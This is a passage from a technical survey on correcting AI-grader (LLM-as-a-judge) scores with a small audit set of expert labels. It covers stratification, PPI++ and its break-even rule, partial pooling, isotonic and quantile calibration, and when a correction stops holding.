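A team can also estimate the scatter from a pilot, which uses some of the labels to decide where to place the rest. Liu and colleagues used at least a fifth of their labels for the pilot. For all 19 systems on AttributedQA, quotas based on the pilot gave a larger error than quotas based on the grader's confidence. Averaging the two sets of quotas gave a smaller error than using confidence alone for 17 of the systems, typically by 7%, but for only one of the eight preference tests.

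More elaborate methods choose individual items for labelling instead of setting quotas, and their apparent benefit depends heavily on what they are compared with. One such method, RobustASI, beat its own version with uniform sampling on 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple average with ten score bins on only four. Measuring effective sample size against a plain random sample can therefore make a complicated method look necessary when sorting items into score bins would have done better.

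### Rankings and confidence intervals

Labeling quotas that make each system's average more precise can still make it harder to pick the best system. With 250 labels per system on AttributedQA, confidence-based quotas gave a smaller error than proportional ones for most systems, but the best system was identified in 97.2% of simulations with confidence-based quotas and 99.1% with proportional ones. With 100 labels per system, the wrong system was picked 14.2% of the time with confidence-based quotas and 10.1% with proportional ones.

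A ranking depends on the differences between systems' averages. When two systems answer the same questions and experts label many of the same ones, the errors in the two averages tend to move together and partly cancel in the difference. Quotas tailored to each system can reduce this cancellation. In the AttributedQA simulations, the lost cancellation accounted for about 80% of the increase in error for an average pair of systems. For the winner and its two closest rivals, most of the increase came from less precise estimates of the individual systems. A developer who wants to pick one model should therefore check how often a sampling plan leads to the right choice.

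Confidence intervals can be unreliable even when the estimates are good. When quotas are learned from a pilot, the simplest estimate pools all the labels in each stratum. On AttributedQA, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75 to 91% of the time. This is partly due to bias, because the pilot labels influence how many more labels a stratum receives, and therefore their own weight in the average.

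Liu and colleagues also tried combining the labels in a way that removes the bias and makes both the estimate and its estimated variance correct on average, but the intervals still contained the true value only 85 to 93% of the time. A few very high variance estimates offset many low ones. The typical estimate was only 55 to 75% of the true variance, so most intervals were too narrow. Fixed quotas avoid the bias from the pilot, but they can also produce intervals that are too narrow when strata are small. For one AttributedQA system with 100 labels in ten bins and confidence-based quotas, the 95% intervals contained the true value 85.5% of the time.

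## How finely can the items be divided when expert labels are few?

A grader is more likely to make one consistent kind of error on Spanish legal questions than on all questions, so a single straight-line correction becomes more plausible as strata get narrower. But each division leaves fewer expert labels per stratum. If 100 labels are split evenly, five strata get 20 each, but twenty strata get only 5, and a line fitted to 5 noisy points can be far from the right one.

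The slope is the fragile part. Let s be the standard deviation of the expert labels around the stratum's true line, and τ the standard deviation of the grader's scores in the stratum. For normally distributed scores, the standard error of the fitted slope is

s / (τ √(n_k − 3)).

In the earlier three-stratum example, the code answers have a slope of 0.7, with s = 1.2 and τ = 1.5. The slope's standard error is 0.19 with 20 labels, 0.36 with 8 and 0.57 with 5.

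### When a fitted slope is worse than none

The estimate for a stratum is the experts' average plus the slope times the gap between two score means. If the analyst knew the true slope b, the correction would lower the variance of the experts' average by b²τ²/n_k. Errors in the fitted slope add back s²/(n_k(n_k − 3)) on average. So fitting a slope pays only if the true slope is larger than its own standard error. In terms of the correlation ρ between scores and labels within the stratum, b²τ²/s² equals ρ²/(1 − ρ²), and the condition becomes

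ρ² > 1/(n_k − 2).

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves this rule for normally distributed scores and labels. With 8 labels in a stratum, ρ has to exceed 1/√6, or about 0.41, for the corrected average to be more precise than the experts' average alone.

| Labels in the stratum | Smallest useful ρ | Variance relative to experts alone, if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
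| 8 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.77 |

With a known slope, the last column would be 0.75 in every row. The long-form answers in the earlier example have a ρ² of only 0.10, so they need more than 12 labels. If the developer split their 30 labels among three genres and fitted a slope in each, the variance would be about 3% higher than if they ignored the grader.

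The rule agrees with much older work on simulation. A control variate is a second quantity that correlates with the one of interest and whose average is known, which is the role the grader's score plays here. As Mani and colleagues note, Lavenberg and Welch worked out in 1981 what it costs to estimate the coefficient from the same data. With one control variate and normal data, the variance relative to the plain average is

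(1 − ρ²)(n − 2)/(n − 3),

which falls below 1 exactly when ρ² exceeds 1/(n − 2). The variance formula in *No Free Lunch* is slightly different because it takes the variance of the scores as known from the unlabelled items, but the break-even point is the same.

Real data can require more labels than the rule for normal data implies. Mani and colleagues tested PPI++ with predictions from AlphaFold, a model of protein structure, that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. The rule implies that 4 labels should be enough, but PPI++ needed about 10 to beat the labels alone. They also tested cross-fitting, which estimates the slope on one half of the labels, applies it to the other half, and then swaps the halves. Its condition is ρ² > 1/(n/2 − 2), which implies 8 labels, but it needed about 20. It seems best to treat the rule as a minimum.

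The usual confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem. Without cross-fitting, the standard variance estimate for PPI++ is always lower than the estimate for the average of the expert labels, even when PPI++ has the larger true error. In the AlphaFold test with 20 labels, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

### The refusal experiment

Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found the same failure when estimating how often language models refuse requests. They had over 50,000 prompts and answers from several models, and people had marked which answers were refusals. For each audit set size, they drew 350 random samples, added 1,000 unlabelled answers to each, and compared the estimates with the refusal rate in the full dataset.

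With all the models pooled, PPI++ did better than the human labels alone. For individual models, its error was about 30% lower than that of the labels alone in some cases and up to 20% higher in others.

Eyre and Madras propose two remedies. One is ridge regression, which adds a positive number α to the denominator of the slope:

Cov(Y, Z) / (Var(Z) + α).

Ridge regression pulls the slope toward zero, and cross-validation on the labelled items determines how far. The other remedy replaces the straight line with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1 and so suits yes/no labels. Where PPI++ did worse than the labels alone, both remedies beat them by about 10%. This advantage was largest at around 20 labels. With more labels, ridge gave nearly the same results as PPI++, while the sigmoid version needed a further adjustment to avoid getting worse.

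In the cases where PPI++ failed, the machine's verdicts had low variance. Eyre and Madras offer a formula to explain this, but it can't be right as printed, because it depends on the average score, and adding a constant to every score leaves the estimate unchanged. A simpler explanation is that low variance in a yes/no verdict means one of the two verdicts is rare. If the machine flags 5% of answers as refusals, 20 labelled answers contain one flagged answer on average, and the slope then depends on that single answer.

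### A floor of 15 labels

Arawjo's evalstats, a software package for analysing small AI evaluations, reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels per condition, for example per system in a comparison. Arawjo describes this cutoff as only loosely based on two findings. One is that, in Arawjo's simulations, it was hardest at a sample size of 15 to prevent false findings without also missing real differences. The other is Eyre and Madras's finding about very small samples.

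The floor of 15 labels is well above the break-even point for most graders, since a ρ² of only 0.08 is enough to break even with that many. Arawjo sets a higher standard, recommending at least 30 labels and a ρ² of 0.4 or more, and advises discarding the grader's scores if ρ² is below 0.2. Even at 0.4, the gain can be modest. With 30 labels and 300 scored items per condition, it is equivalent to about 17 extra labels.

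These numbers are for conditions, but a stratum with its own line needs roughly as many labels. With 100 labels, a minimum of 15 per stratum would allow six strata, and the recommended 30 would allow three. More strata are possible if some can share a slope.

### Corrections that need fewer labels

Fixing the slope at a value c instead of fitting it adds (b − c)²τ²/n_k to the variance. So a fixed slope does better than a fitted one whenever it is within one standard error of the true slope.

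The plain shift fixes the slope at 1, so it requires estimating only the average error in each stratum. For the code answers, whose true slope is 0.7, a fitted slope is better than the plain shift with 20 labels, when the fitted slope's standard error is 0.19, but worse with 8, when its standard error is 0.36. The shift requires a grader that uses the experts' scale reasonably well, because if the true slope is below 0.5, as it is for the long-form answers, shifting gives a less precise average than ignoring the grader.

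A shared slope adds one coefficient for the whole evaluation. Suppose 100 labels are spread evenly over 20 strata that have the same slope, noise and spread of scores. Fitting 20 separate slopes adds 50% to the variance, while fitting one shared slope adds about 1%. Separate intercepts add almost no variance, because each stratum's estimate already starts from its own expert average. When the slopes differ, a stratum should get its own slope once the difference exceeds the standard error. The long-form slope of 0.4 is 0.31 below the shared slope of 0.71, so a separate slope becomes worthwhile at about 18 labels.

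Ridge regression fits a slope but shrinks it toward zero. A penalty α equal to the variance of the scores halves the slope. Arawjo's software instead shrinks the slope toward a target estimated from the labels. This can reduce statistical power by a few percentage points when the grader is very good.

Partial pooling pulls each stratum's result toward the average of all strata. If the true values vary between strata with variance σ², and the stratum's own estimate has sampling variance d_k, then the weight on its own estimate is

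σ² / (σ² + d_k),

and the rest of the weight goes to the average. The formula comes from small area estimation, a branch of survey statistics that produces figures for regions or groups with few respondents. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI evaluations.

For example, suppose a grader's error averages 0.5 points over all strata, and the stratum averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. In each of two strata, the average error on the audited items is 2 points, but one stratum has 5 labels and the other has 50. Individual errors within each stratum have a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

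| | 5 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variance of the stratum's own estimate | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Weight on the stratum's own estimate | 36% | 85% |
| Estimated grader error after pooling | 1.04 | 1.77 |
| Typical mistake without pooling | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Typical mistake with pooling | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Pooling barely helps the stratum with 50 labels, but it reduces the typical error for the stratum with 5 labels by 40%. It pulls slopes further toward the average across strata because they are harder to estimate. If the true slopes vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the scores also have a standard deviation of 1.5, pooling gives a stratum's own slope estimate a weight of only 7% when it has 5 labels and 65% when it has 50.

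Morandi fits a separate line for each scoring rubric, with partial pooling for both the intercept and the slope. Five labelled items are almost too few to determine a single rubric's slope, but other rubrics can supply a plausible range. Morandi also treats a slope that is probably below about 0.3 as a sign that the grader no longer follows human judgement and that someone should check its prompt. Because the slope also depends on the scales of the scores and labels, it would be safer to check the correlation as well. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) lists fitting such corrections jointly across different tasks or rubrics as an open problem.

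Pulling intercepts together can bias a stratum's estimate. If the grader is 2 points too high in the stratum with 5 labels, the pooled estimate of that error will average only 1.04 points. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) warn in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that sharing error corrections between tasks introduces bias whenever the grader's errors differ between them. Borrowing a slope is safer, because the stratum's estimate remains unbiased with any slope that does not depend on its own labels. The bias from pooling intercepts is another reason to keep them separate when estimating the overall average, but pooled intercepts are useful for reporting results stratum by stratum.

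Emmenegger and colleagues also prove that a straight-line correction learned on other tasks gives no large-sample gain over PPI++. Shifting or stretching the scores does not change their correlation with the labels, and PPI++ already fits its own weight. A slope learned on other tasks can therefore help only in small samples, by avoiding the noise of fitting a slope within the stratum.

### Pooling in AI evaluations

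Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested partial pooling on multiple-choice benchmarks with 40 to more than 200 topics each. A program could check every answer, so there was no grader to correct. They estimated a language model's accuracy on each topic from a small sample of questions, pulling the observed accuracy toward a prediction from a regression fitted to all the topics. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times.

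The mean squared error was on average 30% lower than with each topic's own average, and 20% lower than with the regression alone. Confidence intervals were about 20% narrower, and most contained the true value at least 90% of the time, against a target of 95%. Estimates for topics with 15 questions or fewer relied mostly on the regression. On one set of text-generation tasks, where most subgroups were large, pooling raised the error slightly.

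*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) also corrects machine scores. It applies PPI++ within each group, then pulls the result toward another value. In a test on groups of Amazon reviews, 20% of the reviews had labels, and the scores came from a language model with or without tuning for the task. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000.

| Estimate for each group | Untuned model | Tuned model |
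|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Model scores alone | 41.3 | 3.9 |
| PPI++ within the group | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| PPI++, pulled toward the average of all groups | 9.3 | 6.3 |
| PPI++, pulled toward the group's own model average | 8.5 | 3.3 |

With the tuned model, pulling each group's estimate toward the average of all groups gained nothing, but pulling it toward the model's own average for that group nearly halved the error. A good grader may therefore be a better guide to a small stratum than the other strata are. The amount of pooling stays small if the grader's averages are unreliable. The best method was closer to the truth than the labels alone in most groups but not all: 71% with the untuned model and 81% with the tuned one.

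Kawano and colleagues' method is the closest to the stratified correction described here. They fit one slope across all groups, use it to correct each group's average, and then partially pool the corrected averages. When groups belong to larger categories, the method can pool each group first with others in its category. In one example, with 34 task types in five benchmarks, the estimate for a small task type would rely mainly on other types in the same benchmark. On benchmark questions and on conversations that people had rated, the pooled estimates were more accurate than those from each group's own labels, and the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

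All these methods need to estimate σ² from how much the strata differ beyond sampling noise. With only three strata, the estimate is very imprecise, so partial pooling is better suited to evaluations with dozens of strata.

### Choosing the strata

Strata work best when they are based on a likely cause of the grader's errors. The one-station zones of Grenoble were based only on where the instruments were, so there was little reason to expect one line to fit a whole zone.

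Subject is often a good way to divide the items. For datasets without subject categories, Fogliato and colleagues used a program to group questions with similar text, then merged the smaller groups. Language may also affect the grader's errors, but some languages tend to have far fewer items than others. A language that makes up 2% of an evaluation gets 2 of 100 labels under proportional sampling, so it needs either extra labels or an estimate that also uses labels from other languages.

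Bands of grader score are the simplest choice when only the overall average matters. Liu and colleagues found that ten bands capture most of the grader's benefit and that adding a slope then helps little. Bands do not help much with comparisons. If a grader favours long answers, for example, a mediocre long answer and a good short one end up in the same band.

A fair comparison of systems may require stratifying by the model that wrote each answer, but this uses up labels quickly. Nineteen systems with 15 labels each would need 285 labels.

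The analyst should choose how to divide the answers before seeing the expert labels. Suppose a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and are unrelated to anything about the answers. An analyst with 100 labels tries 20 unrelated ways of dividing the answers in half. For each division, the difference in average error between the halves has a standard error of 0.4 points. The largest of the 20 differences will typically be about 0.85 points, and there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the analyst keeps that division, the two halves will get different corrections because of chance alone. The division will also seem to fit the labels better than it really does, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

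Medical researchers face the same problem when they look for patients who respond unusually well to a drug. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) says the difficulties of subgroup analysis include imprecise estimates, repeated testing and a tendency to read too much into extreme results. It also cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that pooled estimates can predict results better than separate ones.

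If the strata have to be chosen using the expert labels, some labels should be set aside for that choice and the rest used for fitting. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) recommends a similar approach when deciding whether to add another grader to a panel. It compares the options on separate validation labels and keeps the list short, because each added option makes those labels less reliable for choosing among them.

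### Overlapping and unknown groups

An answer can belong to several groups at once, for example by being long, in French and written by a model from the grader's own family. Strata cannot overlap, so covering every combination of five subjects, four languages and three systems takes 60 strata, which leaves fewer than two labels per stratum in an audit set of 100. A single regression with a shared slope and a separate adjustment for each subject, language and system needs only 11 coefficients. When it is fitted by least squares, the corrected scores in each of these groups have the same average as the expert labels on the audited items, even though the groups overlap. The regression would still miss an error that occurs only in a particular combination, such as French legal questions.

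Multicalibration is a stricter requirement. A grader that compares two answers is calibrated if people prefer the first answer 70% of the time when the grader gives it a 70% chance of being better. This can be true overall even if, among those cases, people prefer the first answer 60% of the time when it is longer and 80% of the time when it is shorter. Multicalibration requires the stated chances to be approximately right at every level of confidence within each of many groups.

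CaLLM, the method in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, is meant to do this without a list of groups. Its inputs are the grader's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. A program searches these inputs for patterns in which the confidence is still too high or too low, and corrects them. The paper proves a limit on the remaining bias in groups that nobody has named. The limit is tight if the program has removed the errors it can find and the inputs capture either membership of the group or the grader's error in it.

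The researchers evaluated CaLLM on five datasets of human preferences and other paired judgements, fitting it on four fifths of each dataset and testing it on the rest. The median reduction in calibration error was about 64% for position bias, 60% for verbosity bias and 46% for family bias. The best competing methods achieved 36%, 22% and 31% respectively. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average.

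Telling the program which groups to check reduced the error further in every case, by about 32% on average for verbosity. The next table shows the largest calibration error among the position groups, in percent.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Groups not named | Groups named |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
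| MT-Bench | 709 | 13.4 | 12.5 |

The errors are larger on the smaller datasets. Part of the difference is measurement noise, since even a perfectly calibrated grader would show some error on a few hundred comparisons. But the program also has less to learn from in a small dataset. On RewardBench, two simpler methods corrected position bias better than CaLLM did until the researchers named the groups.

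Even on MT-Bench, CaLLM learned from more than 560 labelled comparisons, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform with an audit set of 100. Rare groups are a particular weakness because the upper limit on a named group's remaining bias grows roughly with one over the square root of the group's share of the items. The limit is about five times as loose for a group that makes up 1% of the items as for one that makes up 25%.

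## What if the relation between grader and expert is not a straight line?

Extra expert labels give more precise estimates of a stratum's intercept and slope, but they can't make a straight line fit a curved relation. Sunkavalli's twelve graders compressed the scale, scoring the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. A straight line can describe that pattern if the error changes steadily with quality, but not if it changes faster in one part of the scale than in another.

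A common cause is a ceiling, where scores bunch near the top of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), language models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, but two Qwen models gave scores heavily concentrated near 10, especially the larger one. Other graders rarely give high scores. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), people gave 25.4% of their ratings at levels 4 and 5, while five of the graders gave at most 9.3% of their scores at those levels on any trait. An audit set then contains few high scores, so a fitted line is least certain in the range that matters most for a strong system.

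A coarse scale gives answers of noticeably different quality the same score, so the relation has steps. A threshold makes it jump, as when a grader gives at most 4 to any answer without a source but an expert would take off only one point. A stratum can also contain two kinds of item with different relations. If a grader score of 7 corresponds to an expert score of 8 for one kind and 5 for the other, even the best single curve gives a value between the two, and the remedy is to split the stratum.

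### A line fitted mostly to middling answers

Suppose a grader gives every answer 2 points more than an expert would, but never more than 9. In one stratum, the expert would give 25% of the answers a 4, 40% a 5, 25% a 6, 5% an 8 and 5% a 10. The grader gives both of the last two groups a 9. The least-squares line for predicting the expert's score from the grader's score Z is −4.81 + 1.42Z.

| Grader's score | Share of answers | Experts' average | Corrected score |
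|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25% | 4 | 3.70 |
| 7 | 40% | 5 | 5.12 |
| 8 | 25% | 6 | 6.53 |
| 9 | 10% | 9 | 7.95 |

For nine tenths of the answers, the right correction is to subtract 2. The excellent answers make the fitted line steeper, but there are too few of them to raise it enough. Its estimates for them are one point too low on average, and two points too low for those worth 10. Its estimates for answers worth 6 are half a point too high.

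Weighted by the shares, the corrected scores still average 5.4, the same as the experts would give. This is because a least-squares line passes through the point given by the average score and average label, whatever the shape of the true relation.

An analyst can look for such a bend by comparing the line's average error at low, middle and high scores. In this example, about ten of 100 random labels fall in the top group, and their average error has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a gap of one point would be easy to detect. With 20 labels, only about two would fall in that group, and the analyst would probably miss the gap.

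### Why the average survives and comparisons may not

Let f be any map from grader scores to the expert scale, straight or curved. The estimate of the average is

audit mean of Y + (mean of f(Z) over all items − mean of f(Z) over the audit set).

This is the fitted-line estimate with f(Z) in place of bZ. Van der Laan and van der Laan point out that the estimate is unbiased for any f and any number of labels if the audit set is a random sample and the analyst fixes f in advance. Fitting f to the same labels adds a small bias, as fitting the slope b does.

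A poor map makes the estimate less precise. In a large evaluation with n expert labels, the variance of the estimate exceeds the best possible by Var(f(Z) − μ(Z))/n, where f(Z) is the map's prediction at grader score Z and μ(Z) is the experts' average at that score. With 100 labels in the example, the standard error is 0.143 for the experts alone, 0.056 with the line and 0.032 with the right curve. Real graders are noisier than this one, so the curve would usually improve precision less.

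Comparing systems is riskier when one line corrects all of them. Suppose all of system A's answers deserve a 6 and the grader gives them an 8. Half of system B's answers deserve a 4 and get a 6, and the other half deserve a 9 and get a 9. B is better, averaging 6.5 to A's 6.0, but the grader gives B an average of only 7.5 to A's 8. Any line with a positive slope therefore ranks A first, even though it keeps the individual answers in the right order. Correcting each system with its own random audit, as in any comparison between groups, would remove this bias.

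### Outside the audited range

A line also gives corrected values for scores that nobody has audited. Air-quality researchers had this problem with PurpleAir sensors, the subject of the US-wide correction described earlier. An early set of slides, *Purple Air PM 2.5 Performance Across the US*, lists a candidate correction of 0.38 times the raw reading plus 2.94. The final linear correction, which includes a humidity term, was fitted to data averaging only 9 micrograms per cubic metre. In extreme wildfire smoke, concentrations can exceed 300, and the sensors' response may no longer be linear.

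Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues therefore extended the correction in *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke* (2022), adding data from public sensors near official monitors in the summer of 2020. According to a referee's published report, the earlier correction still held at low concentrations, but high concentrations needed a new fit. To the referee's surprise, the new fit did not depend on humidity, so it differed from the earlier correction in more than having a steeper slope.

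The researchers needed reference measurements in smoke to find this out. Similarly, if a new system gets scores that are rare in the audit set, experts should label some of the answers with those scores before anyone extends the existing line to them.

### Isotonic calibration

Isotonic calibration replaces the line with the best-fitting curve that never goes down. It assumes only that answers with higher scores are not worse on average. Suppose five audited answers have grader scores of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 and expert labels of 2, 5, 3, 6 and 9. The labels fall from 5 to 3 between the second and third answers, so the procedure replaces both with their average, 4. The fitted values are then 2, 4, 4, 6 and 9. If an average created a new fall, the procedure would keep averaging neighboring values until no falls remained.

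Van der Laan and van der Laan's version interpolates between audited scores, so a score of 8 becomes 7.5. Scores outside the audited range get the value at the nearest end of that range. The curve is therefore flat outside the range, which is more cautious than extending a line but can be just as wrong.

They prove several results for large random audit sets, on the conditions that the experts' average at each score is bounded and extreme labels are rare:

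- The usual confidence intervals are valid, even though the curve and the estimate use the same labels.
- The estimate is at least as precise as one based on any other nondecreasing map. This includes the plain shift, a line with a positive slope and ignoring the grader altogether.
- If the experts' average really never falls as the score rises, no map of any shape does better.
- With one further mild condition on the true relation, replacing the fitted curve by the true expert average at each of its values would add no precision in large samples.

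These guarantees offer little assurance for small audit sets. In simulations with 20 labels, the isotonic intervals contained the true value only 81 to 87% of the time. Leaving each item out of the fit used to correct it raised this to about 91 to 93%, but made the intervals wider and the estimates less accurate.

Even with more labels, fitting a curve instead of a straight line often improves the estimate of an average only slightly. One simulation, with 400 expert labels and 6,400 unlabelled items, used grader scores deliberately distorted to make the relation curved. The straight line (in effect, PPI++ with an unrestricted weight), the isotonic curve and a smoother curve all had root-mean-square errors between 0.0164 and 0.0166.

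Van der Laan and van der Laan also used public scores from automatic evaluators on tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The line saved 10.1% of the labels with an audit set of 100 and 10.5% with 400. A procedure that could choose between the line and several curves saved 9.4% with 100 and 10.2% with 400. For these evaluators, nearly all the benefit came from getting the scale roughly right.

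A curve can help more when correcting scores for single items. For one evaluator's scores on mathematics problems, the share of correct answers rose from 8% in the lowest of twelve score bands to 92% in the highest. As predictions of correctness, the raw scores had a mean squared error of 0.468, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting one half. An S-shaped curve with only two coefficients, the same number as a line, reduced the error to 0.202 when fitted to 100 labels.

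Dividing grader scores into bands also accounts for a curved relation, because each band has its own expert average. A team that samples its expert labels by score band therefore has little reason to fit a curve to estimate the overall average.

### Matching whole distributions

Quantile matching matches grader scores to expert labels by rank. If 20% of the audited answers have a grader score of 2 or less, and 20% have an expert label of 3 or less, the method converts a grader score of 2 to 3. It uses the distributions of scores and labels, but not which score and label belong to the same answer.

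*Quantiles, Not Points*, from November 2026, compared it with other corrections on five datasets with five-point scales. Four language models produced 62,621 judgements, and the paper held out 30% of the data for testing. The table gives medians across datasets, models and rubrics. The first row is calculated from the reported percentage improvements.

| Correction | Average error per item | Distance between score distributions | Exact matches |
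|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Straight line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

Quantile matching reproduced the spread of human scores best, as it is designed to do. Its advantage on single items was small and may be partly due to how the methods were compared. The results appear to use each method's best checkpoint on the test items. Quantile matching had many checkpoints because it was updated after every label, while the isotonic curve had only one.

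A map that reproduces the spread is not the best one for estimating an average. When scores and labels are normally distributed, quantile matching is a straight line with slope SD(Y)/SD(Z), where SD is the standard deviation. The regression slope is this number times the correlation ρ, and the inverted slope is this number divided by ρ. For the earlier grader that compressed its scores, the three slopes are 2.0, 1.2 and 3.33. With the quantile-matching slope, the variance left after correction is

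Var(Y − bZ) = 2(1 − ρ) Var(Y),

compared with (1 − ρ²) Var(Y) for regression. Quantile matching therefore beats the expert labels alone only if ρ is above 0.5. The study's median rank correlation between graders and people was 0.494. At about that level, quantile matching would save no labels, while a fitted line would save about a quarter.

None of the corrections changed that median rank correlation. For methods fitted once to all the available labels, going from 10% to 100% of the labels reduced the error per item by only 4.3%.

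Every method did badly on BiGGen Bench, which covers nine capabilities and gives each question its own scoring rubric. The researchers had treated the whole benchmark as one task. A score of 3 can mean something different under each rubric, and a more flexible curve cannot account for these differences when its only input is the score. They advise fitting a separate correction for each task or rubric, which amounts to stratifying.

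### A flexible map with 100 or 1,500 labels

Morandi's study from May 2026 tests how many labels a flexible map needs. It compares a hierarchical Bayesian line with a small neural network that moves each score gradually to its corrected value. The experiment had only one rubric, so the hierarchical line had nothing to pool and was in effect an ordinary line.

The data were 1,700 answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 5, with 200 kept for testing. The artificial grader lowered and compressed these scores, then added noise and an S-shaped distortion of up to 0.4 points. This distortion favours the flexible map.

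| Correction | Labels | Average error per item | Correlation with reference | Mismatch between distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Line | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Flexible map | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Flexible map | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

All four versions brought the average within 0.08 points of the reference. Morandi concludes that the line is better with about 100 labels and the flexible map with 1,000 or more. Only the last column supports choosing the line with 100 labels, since the flexible map already had a slightly lower error per item at that size.

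The paper's repeat of the experiment weakens that case. Over 50 new random draws, the line's mismatch averaged 0.060 with 100 labels and 0.058 with 1,500. The original 0.031 was probably a lucky draw, and 0.060 is no better than the flexible map's 0.058. Morandi did not repeat the test for the flexible map, whose results all come from one draw.

On a grader designed to have a bend, the flexible map's error per item was 11% lower than the line's when both were fitted with 1,500 labels. The extra labels did not help the line because 100 were already enough to estimate its two coefficients. On the human scores in *Quantiles, Not Points*, a method modelled on Morandi's had a median error of 0.55, the same as the line's. With an audit set of 100, it seems sensible to start with the line and try a curve only if the errors show a clear bend.

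### Distinctions the grader never made

Every correction discussed here gives the same corrected value to answers with the same score. In the example with the ceiling, answers worth 8 and answers worth 10 both score 9. The best possible correction leaves the 9 unchanged, because 9 is their average, and is still wrong by a point on every answer. If a better system produced only answers worth 10, they would still score 9, so no correction based only on the score could detect the improvement.

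*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a paper mainly about detecting when a grader has changed, includes an example from real graders. A cheap Gemini model and a stronger one scored the same assistant answers on five rubrics. Li used 600 answers to fit corrections from the cheap model's scores to the stronger model's, then tested them on another 600. The last column shows the share of labels saved, calculated from the reported correlations with the earlier formula, ρ².

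| Rubric | Average excess of the cheap score (0–1 scale) | Correlation | Fitted slope | Reduction in error | Share of labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.13 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 19% | 66% |
| Correctness | +0.01 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 6% | 66% |
| Coherence | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 16% | 40% |
| Complexity | +0.16 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 54% | 29% |
| Verbosity | +0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 49% | 5% |

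The straight-line and isotonic corrections gave nearly equal results. Li attributes this to the cheap model's five-level scale, which leaves few points where a fitted curve can change slope. Shifting the scores by a constant already removed most of the error.

On verbosity, the correction halved the error, mostly by removing the average excess of 0.22, but the corrected scores still barely distinguished wordy answers from concise ones. On correctness, the error fell by only 6% because the cheap model's scores were already close. A large drop in error can therefore mean that the original scores were far off, and the corrected scores may still be uninformative. The reference scores came from a stronger model, so the table shows how well a cheap model reproduces them, and expert labels could give different figures.

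*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a similar result with ratings from workers. The best corrected grader explained 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. A single constant, fitted without grader scores, had a similarly small average error over all items. An analyst should therefore compare any correction with the average of the expert labels.

Finer distinctions require new information. The analyst can add the length or type of an answer to the regression, or use the probabilities that some graders assign to each possible score, which can separate a confident 9 from a doubtful one. Comparing answers in pairs can also break ties. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) notes that ties are frequent when language models score one response at a time, and cites work in which comparisons did better.

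Changing the scoring scale may also help. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* that a scale's width, spacing and limits affect both the scores and their calibration, with some of the largest deviations on narrow or shifted ranges. But rewording the instructions may only rescale the scores. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, different prompts changed the GPT-OSS models' scales, but the rankings remained correlated above 0.9.

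After any such change, the team must grade the audited answers again and refit the correction. It can reuse the expert labels because the experts labeled the answers, which have not changed. The rule against tuning a grader on its own audit items also applies to choosing the new scale.

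## When does a correction fitted earlier or elsewhere stop holding?

A team can reuse an audit set for next month's answers, a new system or another subject only if the grader makes the same kinds of error in the new setting. Within each stratum, the grader's errors must depend only on an answer's true quality and on chance, not on who wrote the answer, when the grader scored it, or whether the developer selected or trained the system to score well.

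For a pass/fail grader, the Rogan–Gladen formula requires sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. A regression correction also requires good answers to be as common as before.

An average can still be accurate despite some violations, because errors on different answers may cancel. Landesberg and Narayan therefore require only that the corrected scores be right on average among the new answers. A team needs neither condition if it fits the correction to a new audit set drawn at random from the new answers.

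### One grader and two models

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the language models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Another model, Mistral Large, read each answer's reasoning with the final letter removed and judged whether it led to the correct choice. The answer key supplied the true labels. Fiedler used a third of the 717 biology questions as the audit set and the rest as the test set.

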